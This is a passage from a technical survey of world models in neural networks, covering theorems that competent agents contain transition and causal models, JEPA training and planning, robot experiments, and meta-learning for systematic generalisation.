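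These scores can rise by chance. They tend to be higher for larger networks and for comparisons that pick the best match among many layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure how much similarity chance alone would produce. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend in the whole-arrangement measures largely disappeared after this correction, while agreement about neighbours still rose with scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best-matching layers can itself remove a trend, so they consider wider convergence an open question.

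Researchers also dispute what the agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because the networks might have learned the same spurious correlations.

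Models' representations can converge and still be fractured. The two skull networks produce practically the same colour as each other at every pixel, so a comparison of their outputs would find the same neighbours for almost every pixel, even though the networks compute those colours in very different ways. Likewise, agreement between large models shows that they sort items similarly, but not whether each model has one procedure for adding or many. If standard training does cause fracture, models trained in the same way might share it.

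### Right answers from the wrong features

*Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) reports a network that gave correct outputs for new combinations as well as for inputs it had seen, even though it had not learned the parts being combined.

The networks received a grid containing one coloured object and an instruction to move it in one of two directions, and had to produce the resulting grid. Two shapes, two colours and two directions make eight combinations. The networks trained on four of these. Of the other four, three differed from the nearest training combination in one respect, and the last differed in two.

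Of three standard designs, a transformer produced about 40% of the grids correctly when one thing had changed, while a convolutional network and a fully connected network each produced at most 10%. None of the three produced a correct grid when two things had changed. A network that the researchers designed for the task scored 100% on both tests. It builds its output by copying pixels from the input, choosing first the output column and then the row for each pixel.

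When the researchers plotted where each pixel came from, they found that the network was shifting whole rows and columns. It had formed no separate representation of the object or the movement. They then trained the same design to rotate objects, which does not keep rows and columns together. This network solved some of the cases where one thing had changed but failed where two had.

Whether the network's features were wrong depends on what they are for. Shifting rows and columns is a good way to slide a picture and works for any shape or colour, which is why the network handled the new combinations. But the designers had supplied that method, much as Xu and colleagues supplied the minimum for shortest paths. A network that represented objects and movements separately could in principle have handled both tasks. The researchers trained a separate network for each task, so they did not test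 whether one network could apply what it learned from one task to the other. They also tried only five designs, with little tuning. They recommend testing a network on several kinds of task and examining its features before concluding that it combines concepts as people do.

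## When an agent must have learned a world model

Experiments on particular networks cannot rule out that some other network could do just as well without a world model. Several recent theorems show what an agent of any design must have learned, assuming only that it performs well.

A well-known forerunner of this idea is Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970). As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller always responds to the same state with the same action. People often summarise it as a proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it, but a controller that takes the same action in every state also meets this condition without containing a model of anything.

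### Goals, depth and regret

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that receives a goal, sees the current state and chooses an action. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The lift meets these conditions if the car has a floor display. Suppose the "up" button on floor 3 is worn, so it works 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the car where it is.

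A simple goal is a condition that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of simple goals in it. For example, "reach floor 5, then floor 1, then floor 3" has a depth of 3. A goal can also be a choice between sequences.

Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible one. Here a failure rate, δ, sets the limit:

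agent's chance of achieving the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. Now suppose an agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n. The theorem then guarantees that an observer can use the agent's choices to estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The estimate P̂ satisfies

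|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function, which is a world model as defined in the theorem.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The procedure offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For the worn button, both goals involve ten tries at pressing "up" on floor 3, with the car returning there after each success. The agent can either

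- press "up" first, and then have at most k of the ten tries succeed; or
- press "down" first, and then have more than k of them succeed.

The agent cannot influence how many tries succeed, so the best it can do is choose the more likely goal. Its first press shows which goal it chose.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Down |
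| 6 | 35% | 65% | Down |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Up |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Up |

The observer raises k from zero and notes where the first press changes. Here it changes at 7, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may choose the less likely goal only if it is at least half as likely as the other. The agent can therefore make a mistake when k is 6 or 7, but not when k is 5 or 8, so the estimate must be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

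Ten tries make a goal of depth 21: the first press, plus two sub-goals for each try. Longer goals give better estimates. For P = 0.7, the theorem limits the error as follows:

| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must still have learned an accurate model if it keeps up that standard on very long goals. If the button always works, the error is zero, because one of the two goals is impossible and any agent with a δ below 1 has to avoid it.

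However, an agent can meet the standard while ignoring rare events, including disastrous ones. Suppose the lift jams on one press in a thousand. In 100 tries there is a 90% chance of no jam, so an agent that treats jams as impossible makes the same choices in this test as one that has learned the true rate.

### Agents that need no model

A short-sighted agent pursues only goals that the next state must satisfy. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices place no limits on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose both buttons on floor 3 do the same thing, moving the car up with probability p. Every choice is then optimal, so an agent that always presses "up" is perfect whether p is 1% or 99%. If the buttons differ, the agent needs to know which is better for each goal, but not how likely either is to work. Longer goals require the agent to know more,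 because its first press commits it to a prediction about later events.

An agent may not need a model to reach a single distant destination either, if there is no deadline. Someone who presses lift buttons at random will eventually reach every floor, and so is certain to achieve any goal of the form "eventually reach floor 4". Consistent with this, the error limit gives no information at depth 1. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths do not contradict the theorem, because they were good at one kind of journey and usually failed when given a single detour.

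### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They used a simpler choice, between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the worn button, ten successes in a row have a 2.8% chance, two failures 9% and three failures 2.7%. An agent that prefers two failures to ten successes, but ten successes to three failures, must estimate P at about 0.7.

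With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices. But these agents had built an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment does not show that an agent designed without one will acquire it.

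The number of choices also grows quickly, because each combination of state, action and next state needs its own series of questions. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million such combinations.

### What "containing" a model amounts to

The 2025 conference version had a stronger title, *General agents need world models*. "Contain" fits the result better than "need", because the theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. It also does not restrict how the agent stores the information. An enormous table of correct choices would satisfy it, as would a bag of heuristics that gave the right choice for every goal. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an agent's knowledge is unified or fractured. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model is stricter, because it requires the network's computation to pass through an internal representation of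 the state.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is competent. The either-or goals are close to direct questions about probabilities, so it is not surprising that an agent which handles them well has the information. By contrast, a lift operator could take passengers wherever they wanted for years without knowing whether a worn button works more than seven times in ten. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. However, the agent does not have to master every conceivable goal, because for each probability the proof uses only one either-or goal for each value of k.

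*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original restrictions, extending the results to agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose partly at random. Random choice raises a problem because it lets an agent avoid committing to one goal. An agent that tosses a coin between the two button goals succeeds half the time, however reliable the button is, so it always does at least half as well as the best agent despite having learned nothing.

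For this reason, the theorem for randomised agents requires a δ below 0.5, and its estimates are less precise. With P = 0.7, 100 tries and a δ of 0.25, the largest possible error is about 0.085, compared with 0.053 for an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes also proved a version that greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must handle, because each goal offers only two alternative sequences.

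### Learning by watching and learning by acting

An agent can have an accurate transition function without having learned which events cause which. Suppose a building's records show, for each hour, whether the lift's energy-saving mode was on and whether the lift ran slowly:

| | Slow | Normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mode on | 40% | 10% |
| Mode off | 10% | 40% |

The mode may slow the lift, or an overheating motor may slow the lift and the slowness may switch on the mode. Both explanations fit these figures exactly, and more records of the same kind would not show which is right. An engineer could find out by switching the mode off by hand. The lift would then run slowly 20% of the time if the mode causes the slowness, but still 50% of the time if the slowness switches on the mode. Changing something from outside in this way, regardless of its usual causes, is called an intervention.

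Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which makes good decisions under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. The agent may know which intervention has taken place, but it cannot retrain. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor cannot prescribe at random to see what happens, so must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms.

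The proof again looks for the point at which a decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether the lift will run slowly. It learns that with probability q an engineer will force the lift to run slowly, and will otherwise switch the energy-saving mode off. If r is the chance of slow running with the mode switched off, then

P(slow) = q + (1 − q) · r

A good agent bets on "slow" once this probability exceeds 50%. If the mode causes the slowness, r is 0.2 and the bet changes at q = 0.375. If the slowness causes the mode, r is 0.5 and the agent bets on "slow" for any q above zero. We can therefore infer the direction of causation from the value of q at which the bet changes, even though the agent only places bets.

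Richens and Everitt vary such mixtures to recover the causes and probabilities of everything that influences the agent's score. The recovered model is exact if the agent's decisions are always optimal. If they are slightly worse, the model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causes. The result has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes an outcome's spread but never its average. It also applies only when the agent's decision leaves the environment unchanged, as a bet or a diagnosis does, so it does not cover pressing the lift's buttons. Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended to such cases.

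Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. As long as nobody interferes with the lift, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing whether the lift's mode causes its slowness or the reverse.

Instead of intervening itself, a learner can find out what actions cause from records of actions that someone else chose at random, such as the random walks in the taxi study. Ordinary records are less informative because people usually act for reasons, and those reasons may also affect the outcome.

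### Finding the hidden variables

These theorems describe the environment in terms of states or variables chosen in advance. A network that sees only pixels or words must first work out what the variables are. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, define learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that generate the data. Their definition covers only the state, not how it changes.

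The data alone do not determine the hidden variables. For example, suppose two variables, a and b, can each be 1 or −1. A network could represent them as a and b, or as u = a and v = ab. The second pair contains the same information, because b = uv. Zhang and colleagues explain why a network might learn the true variables by assuming that it is biased towards simple functions. They measure simplicity by degree.

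Any function of such variables is a sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product that it needs:

- a has degree 1.
- "Both a and b are 1" equals (−1 + a + b + ab)/2, which gives 1 for yes and −1 for no. It has degree 2.
- abc has degree 3.

A network that represents a and b can compute b with a function of degree 1, while one that represents u and v needs degree 2. For computing ab, the degrees are swapped. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all possible tasks are equally likely, these differences cancel out and no representation is better than another. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common, the true variables are the best representation. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the solution with the lowest total degree recovers every hidden variable, though the order and signs may differ.

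The number of tasks matters because the network needs to extract the hidden variables only once. Suppose extracting five hidden variables takes a total degree of 20. Each task then takes a further degree of 2, compared with 5 if the network solves it directly from the data. For one task, the total degree is 5 directly and 22 through the hidden variables, and the direct route is provably never worse for a single task. For ten tasks, the total is 50 directly and 40 through the hidden variables.

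Sutskever argues that predicting text leads to a model of the world. Zhang and colleagues make this argument more precise by treating next-token prediction as a very large number of tasks. On their account, the argument holds if the network is biased towards simple functions and most of what it must predict is a simple function of the world's true variables. They also assume that training finds the simplest solution and that in a few tasks the answer is itself a hidden variable, though they suspect this last condition is often unnecessary.

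Choosing the simplest function that fits the training data can also give wrong answers on new cases. If a and b are each 1 or −1, and the training data never include the case where both are −1, then a + b − 1 equals ab in every training case but has a lower degree. In the missing case, it gives −3 instead of 1. The recovery theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every combination of the hidden variables' values can occur in training. A separate theorem covers combinations left out of training, but only for tasks that the hidden variables make much simpler.

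Which functions are simple for a network also depends on its design. A curve such as x², for example, is awkward for ReLU units. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the ReLU units in each layer with units that either square their input or pass it on unchanged, and the network extrapolated quadratic and cubic curves much better. A similar change reduced a transformer's errors on thrown and colliding balls with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly. Squares suit polynomials and falling objects, so the gains come partly from designers supplying the right function. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a network several kinds of unit and letting its bias towards simplicity determine which it uses, but they have tried this only in small experiments.

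### Training on many tasks, long goals and interventions

The theorems suggest how to train a learner so that shortcuts no longer suffice. The learner needs many tasks that depend on the same hidden variables, because for a single task a direct rule is simpler than a representation of those variables. The goals should be long, since one-step goals require only a ranking of actions. Someone also has to intervene in the environment during training, or let the learner do so, because a correlation works as well as a cause until something changes. For the lift, this might mean delivering passengers to several floors in a set order, with buttons of varying reliability and a learner free to switch the energy-saving mode on and off.

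Such training may still fail. The two theorems about agents show that an agent that does well on enough long goals, or under enough interventions, must have a world model. They do not show that any existing method will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt add that no method can learn the causes if the training data don't determine them. An agent might also master the goals it was trained on but fail at others just as long, in which case its success would guarantee very little about its world model.

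These results guarantee only that a fully competent agent has a model of the environment in which it is competent. They all fix the possible states in advance, so mastering the five-storey lift, even with the worn button and the interfering engineer, doesn't show how an agent would respond to a sixth floor. Richens and colleagues accept that where no agent can learn a good enough model beforehand, an agent will have to do some of its learning on the spot.

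## Predicting abstract states instead of pixels or words

A network that predicts the next frame of a video has to predict every pixel, including many that nobody could know in advance. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where the path of a moving object is predictable but the exact position of each blade of grass is not. Yann LeCun proposes that networks instead predict a representation of the future, which can leave such details out. He set out this design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in a 2022 position paper on how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals and plan over several time horizons (abstract reproduced in Benzon, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*).

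### The encoder and the predictor

An encoder turns the present observation oₜ, such as a camera image, into a representation zₜ, which is a list of numbers. The same encoder, or a second one, does this for the next observation. A predictor takes the present representation and an action aₜ, and outputs its estimate of the next representation, ẑₜ₊₁. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, whose team includes LeCun, write this as:

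zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

prediction loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The JEPA loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual representations. Ha and Schmidhuber's system for video games also predicted compressed frames, but they trained its vision network to rebuild the pixels, which rewarded it for keeping all visible detail. The JEPA loss does not include pixels, so in a lift, the encoder could keep which floor the lift is on and discard the scratches on the doors.

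This simple loss handles uncertainty badly. The worn "up" button on floor 3 works 70% of the time, so if the encoder represents each floor by its number, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 3.7, a floor that does not exist. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), describes a "variational" JEPA that predicts a range of possible futures, but the model's developers have so far studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

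### Why the encoder can collapse

The prediction loss also has a useless solution. If the encoder outputs zero for every image and the predictor always predicts zero, the error is zero and the representation contains no information. Researchers call this complete collapse. A network that predicts pixels can't reach zero error this way, because training does not change the pixels it has to predict.

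In dimensional collapse, the representations still vary, but only in some of the available directions. The lift's encoder might record only whether it is day or night, which is very easy to predict from one moment to the next, and leave out which floor the lift is on.

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent collapse. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare the search to a game of Whac-A-Mole. V-JEPA 2 uses a second encoder for the targets. Its weights are a moving average of the first encoder's weights, and the prediction loss never adjusts them directly. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands why. DINO-WM keeps a pretrained encoder fixed, so the encoder can't collapse, but it can't adapt to the task either. PLDM adds so many terms to the loss that they are hard to balance.

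### Spreading the representations out

LeJEPA replaces these safeguards with a single requirement, that the representations of many different inputs should look like random draws from an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Representations that are constant or vary in only a few directions fail this requirement. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that this shape is a good choice when the representation's future use is unknown. If the representation varies more in some directions than in others, a standard linear probe will have a larger bias on at least one task.

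It is hard to check the shape of a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions, so LeJEPA checks it one direction at a time. The method, called SIGReg, works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction in latent space.
2. Measure how far each representation in the batch lies along it.
3. Compare these distances with a standard bell curve.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

According to the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the distances match in every direction, the whole distribution matches. The comparison in step 3 is

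T = ∫ w(t) · |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt

Here φ is the characteristic function of the measured distances, a curve that completely identifies their distribution. The same curve for a standard bell curve is e^(−t²/2), and w(t) is a weight that keeps the total finite. If every representation is zero, φ(t) is 1 for every t, so T is large. The full loss is

total loss = prediction loss + λ · SIGReg

where λ sets the strength of the requirement. In LeJEPA's tests on photographs, the prediction part pulls together the representations of different views of the same picture. A linear probe on the finished representations classified 79% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

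The theorem assumes unlimited directions and data. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg can miss partial collapse in batches of realistic size. They searched for sets of 256 representations that used only 32 of 64 dimensions but made the penalty as small as possible. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of them as isotropic. Checking more directions did not help, because the limit comes from the size of the batch. If the representations fill r of d dimensions evenly, their variance along a direction changes from one direction to another, and these changes have a variance of

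2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

Even when the distribution is a perfect Gaussian, a batch of n samples has a variance of about 2/n by chance. For d = 64 and r = 48, the real effect is 0.010, compared with a chance variance of 0.008 in a batch of 256 and 0.002 in a batch of 1,024. SIGReg rejected such sets only in the larger batch.

Das and Chaudhari also dispute the isotropic Gaussian target, in which the length of a representation is independent of its direction. But shortening the representations of ambiguous images reduces the disagreement between views, which lowers the prediction loss. Their replacement, PolarReg, controls the lengths and angles separately and lets them depend on each other. On ImageNet it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and finished 1.8 percentage points higher. These results are for classifying photographs, so they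 do not show whether PolarReg would improve planning.

### Planning by searching through actions

A trained JEPA can plan without having practised the task. The user supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a representation z_g. The planner then looks for the actions whose predicted outcome, H steps ahead, is closest to it:

cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

Suppose the lift is on floor 2, the picture shows floor 5, and the encoder again represents each floor by its number. With three presses, some of the options are:

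| Presses | Predicted floors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up, up | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Up, up, down | 3, 4, 3 | 4 |
| Down, up, up | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Down, down, down | 1, 1, 1 | 16 |

A robot arm has too many possible movements to list, so V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel use the cross-entropy method. This method samples random sequences of actions, keeps those whose predicted end state is closest to the goal, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the start of the best plan, then takes a new picture and plans again, which limits the effect of prediction errors.

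The method works well only if getting closer in latent space means getting closer to finishing the task. If the lift needed a key from floor 1 before it could go to floor 5, the right first press would increase the distance to the goal. A planner that looks only two presses ahead would go the wrong way. Looking further ahead would help, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially and prediction errors build up.

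### A robot arm in two unfamiliar labs

V-JEPA 2, which a team at Meta that included LeCun released in 2025, is the largest test of the idea on a real robot. The researchers first trained the network to predict the representations of hidden parts of video clips. They used more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, with no record of anyone's actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the positions of its hand. The clips included failed attempts and had no labels saying what the robot was meant to achieve.

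They tested the model on arms of the same type in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which was trained to imitate more than a million demonstrations. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts, ten in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
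| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Oddly, V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it. One reason may be that the researchers gave it two extra pictures for the placing task, one of the hand gripping the object and one of the object near its destination. These pictures divided the task into short steps, so the model did not have to work out their order itself.

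The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had fine-tuned on the same robot data. Choosing each action took 4 minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though the V-JEPA 2 planner evaluated ten times as many options. In the one lab where they compared the two, the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing an object with Cosmos. This is good evidence that planning with representations takes less computation, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate, because Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and another team might tune it better.

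The rooms and objects were new but the arm was familiar, so the test is closer to combinatorial generalisation than to extrapolation. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger movements were unusual in the training data. They also tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked, because the model often had to infer the direction of the arm's movements without seeing its base.

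### Smaller models and a test of surprise

LeWorldModel applies LeJEPA's method to actions. It has only 15 million parameters, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. Maes and colleagues compared it with DINO-WM and PLDM in four simulated worlds. It beat both at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM, whose encoder had learned from about 124 million images, did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

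Both rival models beat it in the simplest world, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that so little varies there that the representations cannot fill a high-dimensional Gaussian without losing structure. The lift, with only five states, might be even harder. LeJEPA's Gaussian requirement is an inductive bias towards worlds in which many things vary.

They also tested LeWorldModel's grasp of physics by measuring its surprise, as developmental psychologists do with babies and as Xie and colleagues did with reversed videos. Surprise here means the gap between the predicted and actual future. When an object suddenly jumped to a random place, surprise rose sharply in all three worlds tested. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. By contrast, the video models that Kang and colleagues trained on moving shapes prioritised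 colour over speed. But a jump to a random place is a gross violation of physics, so the test doesn't show whether surprise would also rise if an object fell 30% too slowly.

Linear probes recovered the block's position from the representation with a correlation of 0.986, and its angle with a correlation of 0.902. A separate network could also redraw the scene from the 192 numbers in each representation. When it redrew sequences that the model had predicted, the scenes kept the overall layout but not details such as the exact angle of the robot's hand. *From Generation to Simulation* describes the lack of readable pictures as JEPA's main drawback, since other software cannot easily use or check its predictions.

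Newer work combines planning with direct control. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one JEPA both to predict the next state and to propose actions, so a robot can act on the proposals immediately or use the predictions to improve them first. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies JEPA to driving. It also cites recent work on planning at several levels of detail, which might reduce the need for people to supply intermediate steps.

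### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun presents this approach as an alternative to language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Paris that language models are useful and handle symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. He said a child learns more about the world by watching it than even the largest chatbot can learn from the internet's text. After 12 years at Meta, he left to build world models at a new company, AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round. Critics usually reply that language models keep passing tests he expected them to fail.

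LeCun counts everything a child sees, so his comparison with children seems to contradict Sutskever's, in which a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a language model's data. If LeCun is right, people may need less text than language models partly because they have taken in so much visual data.

The counter-argument is strong against any claim that text cannot teach a particular fact. It does not settle whether language models have world models, because a model can also pass tests by using heuristics. JEPA has not settled this either, since its robot results mostly concern cups and boxes on a table. The two approaches can also be combined. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, which could then answer questions about videos.

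None of the JEPA experiments above is evidence of what AMI has built. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta, *LeJEPA* lists LeCun at New York University and Meta, and *LeWorldModel* lists him only at New York University.

### Robots that skip the prediction

World action models are robot controllers built from pretrained video generators. They learn to predict both the coming video and the robot's next movements. Because generating video is slow, some developers keep video prediction during training but skip it when the robot is working. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured what these controllers lose by skipping it.

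They trained two versions of a model with the same design, data and training budget. The part that chooses actions could read the network's internal activity for future frames in one version, but only for the present frame in the other. The table shows the success rates in simulation.

| Test | With the future | Without the future |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed camera, lighting, layout or other conditions | 67.72% | 53.75% |
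| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| Unseen tasks, with no data on them | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| Unseen tasks, after training on video without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

Dropping the prediction seems to barely affect performance on familiar tasks, but it lowers performance when conditions change, most of all in the last row. There, the extra video trained only the part of the network that predicts video, so the version without prediction could not use what that part had learned about how the new tasks should unfold.

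However, the robot did not need a clear picture of the future. The video generator normally takes ten passes to turn noise into clear frames. On one group of tasks, using a single pass over pure noise beat the version without future prediction by 8 to 90 percentage points, depending on the test. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points. The noise contains no information about the future, so the benefit must come from the internal representation the network forms while processing it.

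Zhou and colleagues then trained a model to rely on that single pass. It succeeded in 79.5% of tests under changed conditions, more than the model that generated clear frames, and ran 3.8 times as fast. They suggest that unfamiliar lighting or camera angles corrupt a generated picture but have nothing to corrupt in pure noise. Experiments with a real two-armed robot gave similar results. However, all the experiments used one video model with 5 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

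This study tests removing the prediction step, which JEPA planning keeps because the planner must compare a predicted outcome with its goal. The study therefore supports predicting the future while acting, but it does not test JEPA itself. The result with noise fits LeCun's view that a robot needs a representation of the future more than a picture of it, although that representation came from a network that had learned by generating video. When the researchers replaced the noise with zeros, which the video generator had never received in place of future frames, success on unseen tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8%.

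### Whether a robot can follow its own predictions

A robot may fail at an unseen task because it predicts the wrong future, or because it cannot turn a good prediction into movements. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested these causes separately in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*. They trained a network called AoE on 9,637 hours of robot data to infer the movement between two frames. They then gave it either recorded video of unseen tasks or video of the same tasks generated by a world model, and carried out the inferred movements in simulation.

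| Source of the video | Success on LIBERO | Success on RoboTwin (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 57.0% | 60.7% |
| Wan2.2 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Cosmos | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Wan2.2 with the new loss | 47.0% | 40.4% |
| Cosmos with the new loss | 51.7% | 36.4% |

Replaying the original movements succeeded 72.3% of the time on LIBERO, so AoE recovered most of what the recordings contained. The problem was the generated videos, which often showed a plausible background but a flat-looking gripper with its fingers in impossible positions.

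The new loss, VITA, penalises the visual errors that would change the robot's movements:

VITA loss = average of ‖f(o, ô) − f(o, o′)‖² + ‖f(o, ô) − v‖²

Here o is the present frame, o′ the recorded future, ô the generated future and f the output of AoE. The target v comes from the robot's actual movement. A misplaced finger raises the loss much more than a wrong shade on the wall, which barely changes AoE's output.

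AoE was used both to train the video models and to evaluate them, so they might have learned to generate images that suit AoE in particular. The loss also helped two world action models that choose their own movements, which makes this explanation less likely. One of them, LingBot-VA, improved from 35.1% to 47.2% under changed conditions.

These failures support LeCun's complaint that predicting pixels wastes effort on irrelevant details. But the solution kept the pixels and added information about which of them affect the robot's actions. The basic JEPA loss contains no such information and favours whatever is predictable, which may include a slowly moving shadow but not the angle of a finger. Supplying that information took a lot of data. With 500 hours of robot data, AoE succeeded on only 1.7% of unseen tasks, even when given real recordings.

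## Building a model of a new problem at test time

Training on a five-storey lift cannot prepare a network for a sixth floor, so an agent that encounters one has to revise its model at test time. A network can do this without changing its parameters if it has learned to infer new rules from examples. It can also keep training on the new problem, or a language model can write the new rules as a computer program.

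### An invented language

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human abilities come in connected sets, a property they called systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that combines symbols by rules has this property by default, but a neural network that can handle one of these sentences is not guaranteed to handle the other.

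Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, took up this challenge using meta-learning, or learning to learn. They tested people and networks on a small invented language, in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations on them:

| Instruction | What the new word does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| dax | Names a colour | red |
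| wif | Names a colour | green |
| lug | Names a colour | blue |
| dax fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | red, red, red |
| wif blicket dax | Puts the first colour on both sides of the second | green, red, green |
| dax kiki lug | Swaps what is on its left and right | blue, red |

Instructions can contain several operations. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "kiki" swaps the green, red, green on its left with the blue on its right, so the answer is blue, green, red, green. A fourth colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, so any instruction that used it with an operation was a new combination.

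Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered ten new instructions. They were right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples.

A network trained on one such language could simply memorise what "dax" means. Lake and Baroni prevented this by constantly changing the language:

1. Generate a random grammar, which gives colours to four words and operations to three others.
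2. Give the network up to 14 examples from this language and a new instruction, all as one input.
3. Adjust the parameters to make the right answer more probable.
4. Repeat with other grammars, 100,000 in all.

Since "dax" can mean something different in each grammar, the network does better by learning to infer a language from its examples. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so what it infers about a new language exists only in its activations while it processes the examples.

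The best of ten training runs produced a network with only 1.4 million parameters that answered every test instruction correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers from the network's probabilities, 82.4% were correct, close to the 80.7% that people scored. This match is partly a result of the training data, in which they had replaced some correct answers with typical human mistakes, at about the rate that people made them.

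Lake and Baroni also tried the method on SCAN, a test in which networks translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions. The training data showed "jump" only by itself. An ordinary transformer failed on 99% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words, while one trained with meta-learning failed on 0.2%. But the second network failed every time on action sequences longer than those in training and, in another test, on new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works if the new problem as a whole resembles the training problems, even when the question differs from the examples supplied with it.

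### From "three times" to "nine times"

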